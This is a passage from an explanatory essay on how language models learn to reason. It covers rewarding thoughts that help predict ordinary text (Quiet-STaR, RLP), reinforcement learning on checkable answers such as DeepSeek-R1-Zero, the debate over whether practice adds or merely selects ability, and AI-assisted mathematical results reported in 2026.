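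The smallest of three generators produced the best writing average. It had 4 billion parameters, fewer than the student, but size is an imperfect guide to skill here because it belonged to a newer family of models. The generators' writing averages also differed by less than one point.

This method reconstructs the thinking with hindsight. The generator's plan for a paper includes summaries of the finished sections, and before writing the deliberation for one section it reads summaries of the later ones, so the plan always succeeds. A scientist who planned three experiments, saw two fail and rewrote the introduction would appear in the training data as someone who intended to report one experiment from the start. This closely resembles the tidy story Medawar complained about, except that it now includes the planning. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the original authors' actual deliberation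 remains unknown.

### Comparing inferred thoughts with real ones

For text written by a reasoning model, developers have both the answer and the thinking behind it. Wang and colleagues used such pairs to train a generator to reconstruct the thinking from a question and its answer. They then used the generator to write thoughts for ordinary web pages.

The student trained on this generator's thoughts did better than the one trained on a prompted generator's thoughts on five of eight tests and worse on three, mostly by small margins. It should have had a clear advantage if inferred thoughts were useful because they faithfully reconstructed the author's thinking. The result is not decisive, because what the generator learned from the real thinking behind a model's answers may not have carried over to human web pages. But together with the mismatched thoughts that still worked on MATH, it suggests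 that a thought can be useful without being what the author was thinking.

To test directly for rationalisation, researchers could have one generator write two sets of thoughts, one after seeing the passage and one from the preceding text alone, and then train an identical student on each set. None of these teams reports such a comparison. In a later stage of training, Tan and colleagues do have the student think before it sees the continuation, but they also change the training method by rewarding thoughts that lead to a good prediction.

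None of the teams compared inferred thoughts with a human record either. Tao's windmill thread would allow such a comparison. Researchers could give a generator only the problem and the printed solution, then check whether its thoughts include anything like the convex hull or the thread's other dead ends. The thread may be in the generator's training data, so a fair test would need a newer problem and a group of people willing to write down their attempts at it, including the wrong ones.

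## Rewarding thoughts that help predict ordinary text

A generator that can see the end of a passage may write thoughts that lead there too conveniently. One remedy is to hide the end and have the model read the beginning, write a thought and then predict what comes next. If the thought helps the model predict the real continuation, training makes similar thoughts more likely. Any text can then serve as a test of reasoning, even without a question, a marked answer or a record of what the author was thinking.

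### From exam questions to web pages

The idea developed from the Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR (2022), the method that Tsilivis and colleagues later applied to parity. In STaR, a model starts with a few examples of reasoning and learns to solve harder questions by training repeatedly on its own successful attempts, but somebody has to supply questions with known answers. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) replaced the known answers with the next words of web pages.

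The model is Mistral 7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, trained further on OpenWebMath. It writes a short thought between two special markers after every token of the text. Writing the thoughts one after another would be far too slow, so each run of the network adds one token to all of them at once. Each thought can draw only on itself and on the text before it.

At first the thoughts make predictions worse, because the model has not been trained on text interrupted in this way. A small additional network therefore sets, at each position, the relative weight of the predictions made with and without the thought. The model writes several thoughts at each position, and each is rewarded according to how much better the model predicts the next few real tokens with it than with the average thought. Training makes the better thoughts more likely. The model also continues to train on ordinary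 next-token prediction.

Without training on either test, the model improved from 5.9 to 10.9 percent on GSM8K and from 36.3 to 47.2 percent on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Training on a more general set of web pages raised the scores less, to 8.1 and 42.6 percent.

In these tests, the model could use its hidden thoughts but could not write out steps before answering. Asking for written steps helped much more than the hidden thoughts did. On a sample of 128 GSM8K problems, the most common answer among eight written solutions was correct 40.6 percent of the time without hidden thoughts and 47.7 percent with them.

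The thoughts hardly improved the prediction of an average token. They mostly helped with hard ones, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. For example, on a page about making magnesium nitride, the model recalled in one thought that the reaction starts with magnesium, which a knowledgeable reader would fill in without effort. This helped it predict that the procedure involves heating the metal.

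Huang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Fast Quiet-STaR* and found similar gains. Mistral's average on four tests rose from 32.0 to 39.2 percent. But they explain that these scores measure the probability the model gives the right answer relative to the other options, so a score can rise without the model choosing correctly more often. On PIQA, which has two options per question, the original model scored 45.9 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model getting used to the format.

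Huang and colleagues then trained a version that predicts without writing any thoughts, and it averaged 41.0 percent. They conclude that the model had absorbed the thinking, but the thoughts may have contributed less to the original gain than it seemed.

### An all-or-nothing reward

Dong, Dong and colleagues (June 2025) introduced Reinforcement Pre-Training, in which the model reasons at length and then predicts how the text continues. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends where a token ends. Otherwise it is 0, even if the model chose a good synonym.

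The training text was 4,428 competition problems with their solutions. A small model picked out the positions where the next token was hard to predict. The model being trained had 14 billion parameters and had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces.

That experience did not transfer at first. On the easiest of three sets of test positions, the model predicted 41.6 percent of tokens correctly when it answered directly, but only 3.3 percent when it reasoned first. Training raised its accuracy with reasoning to 45.1 percent, 3.5 points above answering directly. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning to use reasoning for an unfamiliar task.

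In one of the published thoughts, the model is predicting the word after "we can go over some" in a text on calculating the length of a vector. It lists "examples", "steps" and "methods" as candidates and refers to what teaching materials usually say at this point. This is a sensible way to predict the word, but it involves no mathematics.

The model did become better at solving problems. Its score on 200 questions with checkable answers rose from 51.2 to 56.3 percent.

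### Credit for partial help

In October 2025 Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, proposed a reward that gives credit for partial help. The reward for a thought c is

r(c) = log p(x | context, c) − log p̄(x | context)

where x is the real next token. The first term is its log-probability after the thought. The second is its log-probability without a thought, according to a copy of the network that lags slightly behind in training. On average, the reward equals the amount by which the thought lowers the prediction loss.

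Yudkowsky's list of products and their prime factors makes a good example. Suppose the text has reached "8,051 =" and the next token is 83, which has a probability of 0.02 without a thought. The network writes four thoughts, with these invented probabilities:

| Thought | Probability of 83 | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,051 is 90² − 7², so it is (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) | 0.90 | 3.81 | 3.03 |
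| The last digits of the factors must be 1 and 1, 3 and 7, or 9 and 9 | 0.04 | 0.69 | −0.09 |
| The list gives the factors of each number | 0.02 | 0 | −0.78 |
| 7 divides 8,051 (it leaves a remainder of 1) | 0.005 | −1.39 | −2.16 |

Training makes the first thought more likely and the others less likely. The second thought helped a little, but less than the average, which the first thought raised. If no thought had contained the factors, the second would have been the best of the group and training would have made it more likely, whereas the all-or-nothing rule would usually have given it no reward.

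RLP has no ordinary next-token loss, so the model does not directly learn to reproduce the training text. RLP uses the text to test the model's thoughts, and it changes the network only by making the tokens of those thoughts more or less likely.

### What RLP gained

Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied RLP to the model Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using a billion tokens from academic papers, mathematics textbooks and web data. They tested the thoughts on one randomly chosen token in each document, so only a small fraction of the billion tokens produced a reward. They trained another copy of the model on the same text with ordinary next-token prediction. All versions then received the same fine-tuning on reasoning traces and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The table gives average scores in percent.

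| Model | Mathematics | Science | Overall | Overall after later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 24.4 | 34.5 | 30.3 | 39.3 |
| Ordinary further training | 30.8 | 32.0 | 30.9 | 39.9 |
| RLP | 31.7 | 39.7 | 36.0 | 42.5 |

In mathematics, RLP led ordinary further training by only about one point. (The paper's table understates the mathematics averages because the researchers divided the total of the five listed scores by six. The corrected lead is 1.2 points.) Most of the overall lead comes from the science tests, which include MMLU and count twice in the overall average. Ordinary training lowered the model's MMLU score from 50.1 to 42.0 percent, while RLP raised it to 56.1 percent, so RLP's advantage is partly that it avoided this drop.

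RLP also used much more computation on the same text, so Hatamizadeh and colleagues ran another comparison with equal computation. RLP trained on 170 million tokens and ordinary prediction on 6 billion. RLP averaged 43.4 percent and ordinary prediction 38.0, and this time RLP led by about six points in mathematics. But both methods trained on a collection of reasoning problems, so this is weaker evidence about ordinary prose. RLP did almost as well on web data, with 42.1 percent, though the paper describes that data as question-and-answer pairs taken from web pages.

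They also applied RLP to a 12-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, using 250 million tokens and starting from a version already trained on 19.8 trillion. The resulting model averaged 61.3 percent, compared with 42.8 percent for the version that continued ordinary training to 20 trillion tokens.

A gain that large from so little text suggests that RLP mostly helped the model use what it already knew. Its MMLU score rose from 54.1 to 78.8 percent, and it could hardly have learned that much science from a few hundred million tokens. But its score on AMC23, a set of competition problems, fell from 70.6 to 57.2 percent. After identical later training, the overall averages were 68.1 and 65.3 percent.

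### Predicting the meaning of a passage

The exact next word is often a matter of style. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had models think and then write the whole next sentence. Another model judged whether that sentence meant the same as the real one, so different wording could still earn the reward. In some exercises, the model writing the sentence also saw the one that came after it. After this training, Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 20.6 to 27.2 percent.

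Tan and colleagues used a similar reward in January 2026, after training Llama-3-8B on text with inserted thoughts. The model generated thoughts about the beginning of a passage and then wrote a continuation, and gpt-oss-120b judged whether the continuation matched the real one. Its average score on five reasoning tests rose from 22.2 to 33.9 percent.

Qwen3-8B, which already reasoned well, gained much less. Training on inserted thoughts had made it worse at mathematics, and the rewards mainly reversed that loss. Its GSM8K score rose back to 89.1 percent, just short of its original level, and its scores on three other mathematics tests ended within about a point of where they had started. It also gained nearly four points on graduate-level science questions.

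Most of these leads shrank after further training with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, in some cases preceded by fine-tuning. The table shows each lead in percentage points over the closest comparable model trained without rewarded thoughts. The tests differ from row to row.

| Experiment | Lead before later training | Lead after |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, 14 billion parameters | 5.1 | 5.6 |
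| Li, Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024 | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues, 1.7 billion parameters | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues, 12 billion parameters | 18.5 | 2.8 |
| Tan and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | 11.7 | 3.6 |

Later training evidently provides much of the benefit of rewarded thoughts, but not all of it. The exception in the first row is based on only 200 questions, so it may be due to chance.

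### Ordinary prediction as a rival

Several of these studies compared rewarded thoughts with ordinary training on the same text. This comparison can be unfair when the model already reasons at length. In the experiment by Dong and colleagues, ordinary training on the competition solutions cut the model's score from 51.2 to 10.7 percent. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* that training on brief solutions alone disrupts the format of a model's long reasoning, so they mixed in long reasoning traces.

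They used Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, 421,000 brief solutions from a mathematics website, and 152,000 traces by DeepSeek-V3.2. They trained one version of the model on the solutions and traces together, by ordinary next-token prediction. They trained two others on the traces first, then rewarded them for thoughts that predicted the solutions, one token by token, as in Reinforcement Pre-Training, and the other sentence by sentence. All versions finished with the same reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

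The mixture averaged 67.4 percent on six sets of competition mathematics problems. Rewarding predictions of the next token gave 64.2 percent, and rewarding predictions of the next sentence gave 63.6. A version that never trained on the brief solutions averaged about 59. Training on the solutions with rewarded thoughts therefore raised the score, but ordinary prediction raised it more and used less than a sixtieth of the computation.

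Before the final stage, the mixture averaged only 27.5 percent on nine tests, roughly 20 points below every other version, because it switched between two formats and sometimes skipped its reasoning altogether. Reinforcement learning fixed this, and the mixture ended with the highest average, 61.1 percent.

Tang and colleagues also examined why the rewards did not help more. In a sample of 2,048 positions that the method had selected as hard, the model could already predict about 48 percent of the tokens without a thought. With thoughts, its accuracy rose from 29 to 55 percent during training, while the thoughts became shorter and came to follow a few templates that completed the nearest phrase. Preventing this collapse made the final results slightly worse. Adding a stage of rewarded thoughts after training on the mixture did not help either.

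These results come from one base model and one subject, and Tang and colleagues did not test RLP's reward, which gives partial credit. But the results seriously challenge the claim that a model needs a special reward to learn reasoning from plain text. They also fit the parity experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues, where reinforcement learning likewise built on a mixture of worked examples and bare answers.

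### The cost of thinking at every token

Huang and colleagues found that Mistral took 0.028 seconds to produce its first token normally and 0.738 seconds with thoughts of 16 tokens, about 26 times as long. They dropped the thoughts after training, which removes this delay but doesn't reduce the compute needed for training.

In its standard setting, RLP generates 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each, or up to 32,768 tokens in total, to get a reward from one token of text. Doing this at every position in a billion tokens of text could take 33 trillion tokens, more than five times as many as Olmo 3's pretraining. Much shorter thoughts would reduce this total, but with a limit of 64 tokens the model's average score fell to 11.5 percent, far below the base model's.

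Developers therefore have to choose where the model should think. A token can be hard to predict because it requires reasoning or because the author made an arbitrary choice, and the filter in Reinforcement Pre-Training cannot distinguish the two cases. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) rewards thoughts only at selected tokens, uses ordinary prediction on all tokens, and reduces the maximum thought length as training proceeds.

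### The ability a model needs at the start

A reward can only strengthen useful thoughts that the model already writes occasionally. Zelikman and colleagues left open whether their method would work for a model trained from scratch. The later experiments with rewarded thoughts described here all started from trained models, so they did not test this. Dong and colleagues began with a model that had learned from reasoning traces. Li, Li and colleagues first had to fine-tune their model to follow instructions, and Tan and colleagues first trained theirs on a stronger model's thoughts.

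RLP needs no such preparation, but Qwen3-1.7B-Base is not a clean starting point either, given the reasoning data reportedly used in Qwen's mid-training.

Llama models are more informative because their earlier training probably contained less reasoning. With the next-sentence reward, Llama-3.2-3B's score on four-option graduate-level science questions rose from 16.7 to 28.3 percent, slightly above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Its MMLU score stayed at 59.4 percent. Mistral's gains with Quiet-STaR are also modest. These results are not strong evidence that rewarding prediction can teach a model to reason generally if it couldn't already.

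### Whether the reward can favour better thoughts than the author's

The reward depends only on how well the model predicts the text, so the model's thought does not have to resemble the author's. If the author reached a correct conclusion slowly or by luck, a model can get just as much reward by reaching it in a better way.

Correct reasoning can lose reward when the author is wrong. If a page misprints the product of 83 and 97 as 8,015, a thought that multiplies correctly makes the printed number less likely, so it gets less reward than a thought that anticipates the misprint. A correct proof that differs from the author's also gets little reward, because its next sentence is not the one on the page. *BOW* (2025) trains the model to reason about the range of plausible next words, which reduces the pressure to guess one author's choice, but the reward still comes from the real text.

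A developer could instead use better targets. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies a log-probability reward to questions with reference answers, which are at least meant to be correct. Tan and colleagues point out that a model shouldn't always match the human continuation, which may be false or badly written. In a separate experiment, a judge compared the original continuation with a rewritten one and with the model's own attempts, and training favoured the best. They also did this with a model trained from scratch, but rewarded the continuations themselves, with no thoughts before them. A model trained with a judge can do better than the original writer, but only in ways the judge recognises.

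Rewarding the prediction also lets a model explore dead ends. A model that reads the windmill problem could try the convex hull, give it up, and still earn the full reward if its thought ended with the halving line. Next-token prediction on the printed proof doesn't allow this. But the model may rarely think of the halving line. If it did so once in 10,000 attempts, only about one in 600 groups of 16 thoughts would include it. RLP's partial credit could help by rewarding a thought that only suggested looking for something that stays constant, provided this made the proof's opening words more likely.

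## Practice on problems whose answers can be checked

A model rewarded for predicting text still depends on what some author chose to write. If a program can check the answer to a problem, the model doesn't need a written solution. It can try any approach, and training reinforces the attempts that end in the right answer. In principle, a model could learn forms of deliberation that nobody has written down.

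### Learning Go without human games

The early versions of the Go program AlphaGo imitated 100,000 games by top amateurs and then improved by playing against themselves (Quanta Magazine, 2017). AlphaGo Zero skipped the imitation. It started with only the rules and at first placed stones at random, but it went on to find much of standard human strategy and some strategies of its own.

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) describes a network that suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search program uses the network to look ahead and usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. The network then trains to predict the search program's choices and the winner of each game, which makes the next round of search stronger. The search serves as the deliberation, so the system produces its own training examples.

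The researchers also trained a similar network on human games. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught program did, but this didn't make it the stronger player, and the self-taught program was beating it within a day.

Go suits this method because a beginner that plays against itself wins about half its games, so it gets useful feedback from the start. A language model that wrote random tokens would almost never solve a competition problem, so it would have practically no successes to reinforce. A language model therefore has to start from what it learned from text, which makes it hard to tell where its later abilities came from.

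### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without fine-tuning it first. The model has 671 billion parameters and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. They prompted it to write its reasoning between two markers and then give an answer. A program rewarded correct answers and proper use of the markers, regardless of how the model reasoned.

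The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and each attempt received a score relative to the others:

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Here r is the attempt's own reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and all attempts use the markers properly. If four of the 16 are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, it scores +3.87. If none is correct, all rewards are the same, so the model learns nothing from the question.

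Training makes every token of a high-scoring attempt more likely and every token of a low-scoring one less likely, within limits on how much one update can change. If correct attempts include a check of the result more often than wrong ones do, checking becomes more common, although the scoring doesn't reward it directly.

After 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Choosing the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7 percent. DeepSeek-R1, the more polished model that followed, also learned from written examples of reasoning, but it scored only two points higher on a single attempt.

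The attempts also became much longer. Guo and colleagues counted ten words associated with reflection, such as "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" was rare at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. Some of these increases may be due to the longer attempts. The researchers doubled the maximum length at step 8,200, and the attempts suddenly became longer and more accurate at that point.

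In one published attempt, the model has to add up the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squares both sides twice, reaches an equation containing x⁴, and then stops to recheck its steps. This is sensible because squaring can introduce false solutions. A textbook would probably show only the finished solution, written after the author had dealt with them.

Guo and colleagues say that human-written responses "often omit critical reasoning components such as explicit reflection and verification steps", and that imitating them may stop a model from exploring. They trained their base model only on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data, but some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They say that the mathematics and code in the data also exposed the base model to many reasoning traces, which allowed it to produce plausible attempts for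 reinforcement learning to select from. R1-Zero is therefore good evidence that practice can make a model's occasional deliberation consistent, but poor evidence that a model can learn to deliberate without first seeing examples of reasoning.

### Habits that were there before the practice

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, gave two 3-billion-parameter base models the same practice on Countdown puzzles. Both started with similarly low scores. After 250 training steps, Qwen2.5-3B solved about 60 percent and Llama-3.2-3B about 30 percent.

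The researchers looked for four habits: checking a result, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before any practice, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. It also showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than 20 times Qwen's size.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers fine-tuned the small Llama model on Countdown examples written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When these examples included backtracking, Llama learned about as much from practice as Qwen had. Examples that showed the right habits but had only wrong answers worked just as well. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder tokens left Llama at 30 to 35 percent, so extra length alone was not enough.

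Their last experiment is the most directly relevant to human text. They searched 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web pages and found that checking and backtracking were rare. They then made two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each from OpenWebMath, one from pages with the four habits and one from pages with almost none. Llama improved with practice about as much as Qwen after training on the first set, but only a little after training on the second.

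This suggests that the deliberation people leave on the web can prepare a model for practice, if there is enough of it in the training data. One weakness in the evidence is that Qwen2.5-32B rewrote the pages in both sets as questions, thoughts and answers, which may have strengthened the habits in the first set.

Other researchers have found traces of self-correction in base models with no added examples. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) used deliberately misleading problems to test versions of OLMo-2 saved partway through pretraining. Even these versions recovered from some errors, and later ones did so more often. On one programming test, the model learned to point out errors before it learned to correct them. The researchers were surprised to see so much explicit reflection in models trained on ordinary web text.

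Reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit that a pretrained model shows only rarely. In *From Emergence to Control* (2025), a pretrained model reflected on its own work in about 0.6 percent of cases on a set of competition problems. R1-Zero made 512 attempts per training step, so a habit at that rate would appear in about three of them.

How well pretraining prepares a model also seems to depend on the subject. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science even with few practice problems or unreliable rewards. On graph problems, for which pretraining had prepared them less well, they soon stopped learning anything that carried over to new problems. Llama models soon stopped making such progress in every subject tested.

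### Where "wait" comes from

*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tracked how often many open models wrote the word "wait" during training. Olmo 3 wrote it about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after pretraining and 4 times after mid-training, which included thinking traces. Reinforcement learning on mathematics then raised the rate from about 5 to nearly 13.

They also examined 18 cases in which developers had applied reinforcement learning to a base model that hardly ever wrote the word "wait". Accuracy on competition mathematics rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the 18 cases the word remained rarer than once in 20,000 tokens. One model's accuracy rose from 10.8 to 91.4 percent, though its starting score was low partly because of the prompt format. It wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. Similar phrases such as "hold on" and "let me check" did not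 replace the word.

The exception was a version of Qwen3-4B that began to write "wait" about three times per 10,000 tokens, mostly to correct itself. Its base model had written the word once in 434,190 tokens. Kou and colleagues suspect the habit was already latent in the base model, since pretraining for Qwen3 included a stage with extra reasoning and synthetic data.

The word "wait" usually comes from training data, and probably did in R1-Zero, but it is less clear that the behaviour of checking work does. A model can check its work without announcing it, so counting uses of "wait" can miss changes in how it checks. In the Countdown experiment, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" early in practice, but later it tried one combination after another until one worked.

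### Whether practice adds ability or selects it

Researchers have tried to settle where the ability comes from by giving the model many attempts before and after reinforcement learning. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model has a 5 percent chance of solving each problem in a test, and that after reinforcement learning it always solves 60 percent of the problems and never solves the rest.

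| Attempts (k) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% |
| 8 | 34% | 60% |
| 18 | 60% | 60% |
| 64 | 96% | 60% |

In this invented case, practice made the model far more reliable but reduced the range of problems it could solve, and pass@1 shows only the improvement.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, programming and reasoning about images, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better when allowed only a few attempts at each problem, but the original models caught up and overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, as practice continued, the share of training problems solved in a single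 attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

Lucky guesses could explain some of this. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the correct attempts at the hardest AIME problems the base model had solved. For five of the six problems they could judge, at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a guess.

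Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model produce good reasoning more often but doesn't teach it new reasoning. They found that distillation can, because a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tested. Even if the base model sets the upper limit for reinforcement learning, human text may not, because most of the base models they tested came from the Qwen family, whose training data included text generated by other models.

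### Replies with longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether more reinforcement learning would eventually take a model past its base. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) cites a reply by Liu and colleagues, who argue that prolonged training does expand what a model can solve and keeps it ahead. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is another name for reinforcement learning on checkable answers.)

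Another reply, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), looks at individual problems instead of the total. It reports that during practice a model began solving some problems it had failed in all 256 attempts, but stopped solving others. The losses increasingly cancelled the gains. When the researchers restricted training to problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's. Training on problems that the model already solved more often could lower pass@256.

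This is a good reason not to treat a falling total as proof that the model learned nothing new. But it doesn't show that the model had no chance of solving the problems at the start. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average will fail 256 times in a row about 77 percent of the time, so many of the "unsolvable" problems may have been ones the model could already solve, but only rarely.

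*Ring-Zero* (2026) found two phases in the reinforcement learning of a trillion-parameter model. Pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 continued to climb. The paper attributes the early rise to reasoning patterns that were "dormant" after pretraining. This is close to Yue and colleagues' view, except that 1,024 attempts had not been enough to reveal all the patterns before this training.

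*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) takes the stricter view that ordinary reinforcement learning can only make outputs the base model already produces more or less likely. This must be true in the sense that training can't reinforce an attempt that never occurs. But a language model gives nearly every sequence of tokens some tiny probability, so the claim means little without a threshold for how likely an output must be to count.

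Selection can also build on itself. Suppose a solution needs five unusual steps, and the model takes each with probability 1 in 100. It will find the solution once in ten billion attempts, which in practice means never. If training on easier problems rewards each step separately until its probability is one half, the model will find the solution in about 3 percent of attempts. The model can then solve a problem that was out of reach, even though training only selected among things it already did.

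### Experiments that control the pretraining

Zhang and colleagues knew that their arithmetic networks had trained only on problems of up to ten operations, so they could tell what practice added. Reinforcement learning on problems within that range raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. Practice on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the networks could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the networks could almost never solve before. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, so lucky guesses can't explain the gain.

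Zhang and colleagues think this resolves much of the dispute. Pretraining covers competition mathematics and programming well, so a base model can already solve most of the test problems given enough attempts, and practice adds little. Practice adds more on problems just beyond what the model can do reliably.

They also tested how much text a network needs to transfer its skill to a new kind of story. Pretraining included long problems in a familiar setting and only the simplest two-operation problems in a second one. When the second setting was missing or made up 0.1 percent of the data, later practice in it failed. When it made up 1 percent, practice worked even for problems of 20 operations, far harder than the pretraining examples from that setting. The thresholds could be very different in a large model.

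Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, studied the reasoning methods themselves. Their network learned to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". In pretraining it applied one rule at a time. It then practised reducing long strings to a single letter, and was rewarded only for a correctly formatted answer that ended in the right letter.

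Answers were limited to 256 tokens, which was too short to apply one rule at a time on the harder problems. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained network solved none of the 32 test problems in 1,024 attempts each. With practice it began to combine rules. For example, instead of replacing "ae" with "c" and then "bc" with "a", it replaced "bae" directly with "a". These combinations became noticeable after about 5,000 rounds of training, and by about 12,500 rounds they outnumbered single steps. The network reused many of them on other problems and came to solve hard problems within 16 attempts.

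Imitating successful attempts worked less well. Suppose a false shortcut appears in two of four successful attempts and in nine of twelve failures. Training only on the successes, as STaR does, will teach the shortcut in half of the examples, while comparing successes with failures will make it rarer. In the experiment, the network improved faster at first with imitation but then stalled, and most of its shortcuts were invalid.

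These results show that practice can create a method that appears nowhere in the training text, though its individual steps do. They are weaker evidence that practice gave the network a new ability to solve problems, because the length limit kept the pretrained network from using the slow method. The new method is also the opposite of deliberation, since the network learned to leave steps out, much as an experienced author does.

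Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, to simplify logical circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model found short valid solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts beforehand. Some of the combined steps carried over to a pattern that the practice problems had never required. In the letter experiment, such methods emerged only when the single steps were arranged suitably in the pretraining text, so practice did not make up for unsuitable text.

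### New mathematics in 2026

The mathematics of 2026 provides the best evidence that systems which start from human text can reach conclusions that are not in it. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The question is how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives about

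n^(1 + C / log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

Outside mathematicians checked the proof. It disproved a conjecture that most mathematicians had believed for decades, so a model that could only repeat conclusions from its training text would have said the conjecture was true.

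The methods were much less new than the conclusion. Erdős's construction uses the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems and used well-known theorems from algebraic number theory to show suitable ones exist. Specialists knew these theorems but did not expect them to matter for a question about points in a plane. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman adds that AI systems can work for longer than people in unpromising territory without being overwhelmed. A finished proof would hardly show this strength in deliberation.

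A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture appeared in July, and Tao explains it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The conjecture was that a map whose coordinates are polynomials can always be undone by another such map if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. The determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point. For example, the map that takes (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the map that takes (u, v) to (u, v − u²) undoes it.

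Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional map as a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* reports that he found it using the language model Fable 5. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the map with the proof assistant Isabelle and note that another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had prompted the question.

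A counterexample like this resembles the problems that models practise on, because checking it is routine. The check involves calculating a determinant and showing that two different points end up in the same place. Finding the counterexample is harder, and Tao thought brute force would have been highly unlikely to succeed.

Such results can take a very large number of failed attempts. Anthropic describes how an unreleased version of Claude found a new lower bound in work on the Riemann zeta function. A staff member who is not a mathematician had asked it to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens, while the whole windmill thread has fewer than 200 comments.

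Little is public about how these models learned to work like this. OpenAI says only that its system is a general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. The results refute the claim that a system built on human text can only return the conclusions in it, but they don't show how much of the reasoning the models learned from the text and how much from practice.

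Models trained on text from before 1931 could help separate the influence of modern reasoning traces from that of practice. Researchers could measure how often such a model checks its work or abandons an approach, give it practice on mathematics problems with checkable answers, and measure again. If backtracking became common, it must have originated in the old text or the practice, because the model would have seen no modern examples of it.

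## How data quality trades off against model size

A developer who wants a better model can improve the training text or build a larger network. Each can partly replace the other, but how well depends on what is wrong with the text.

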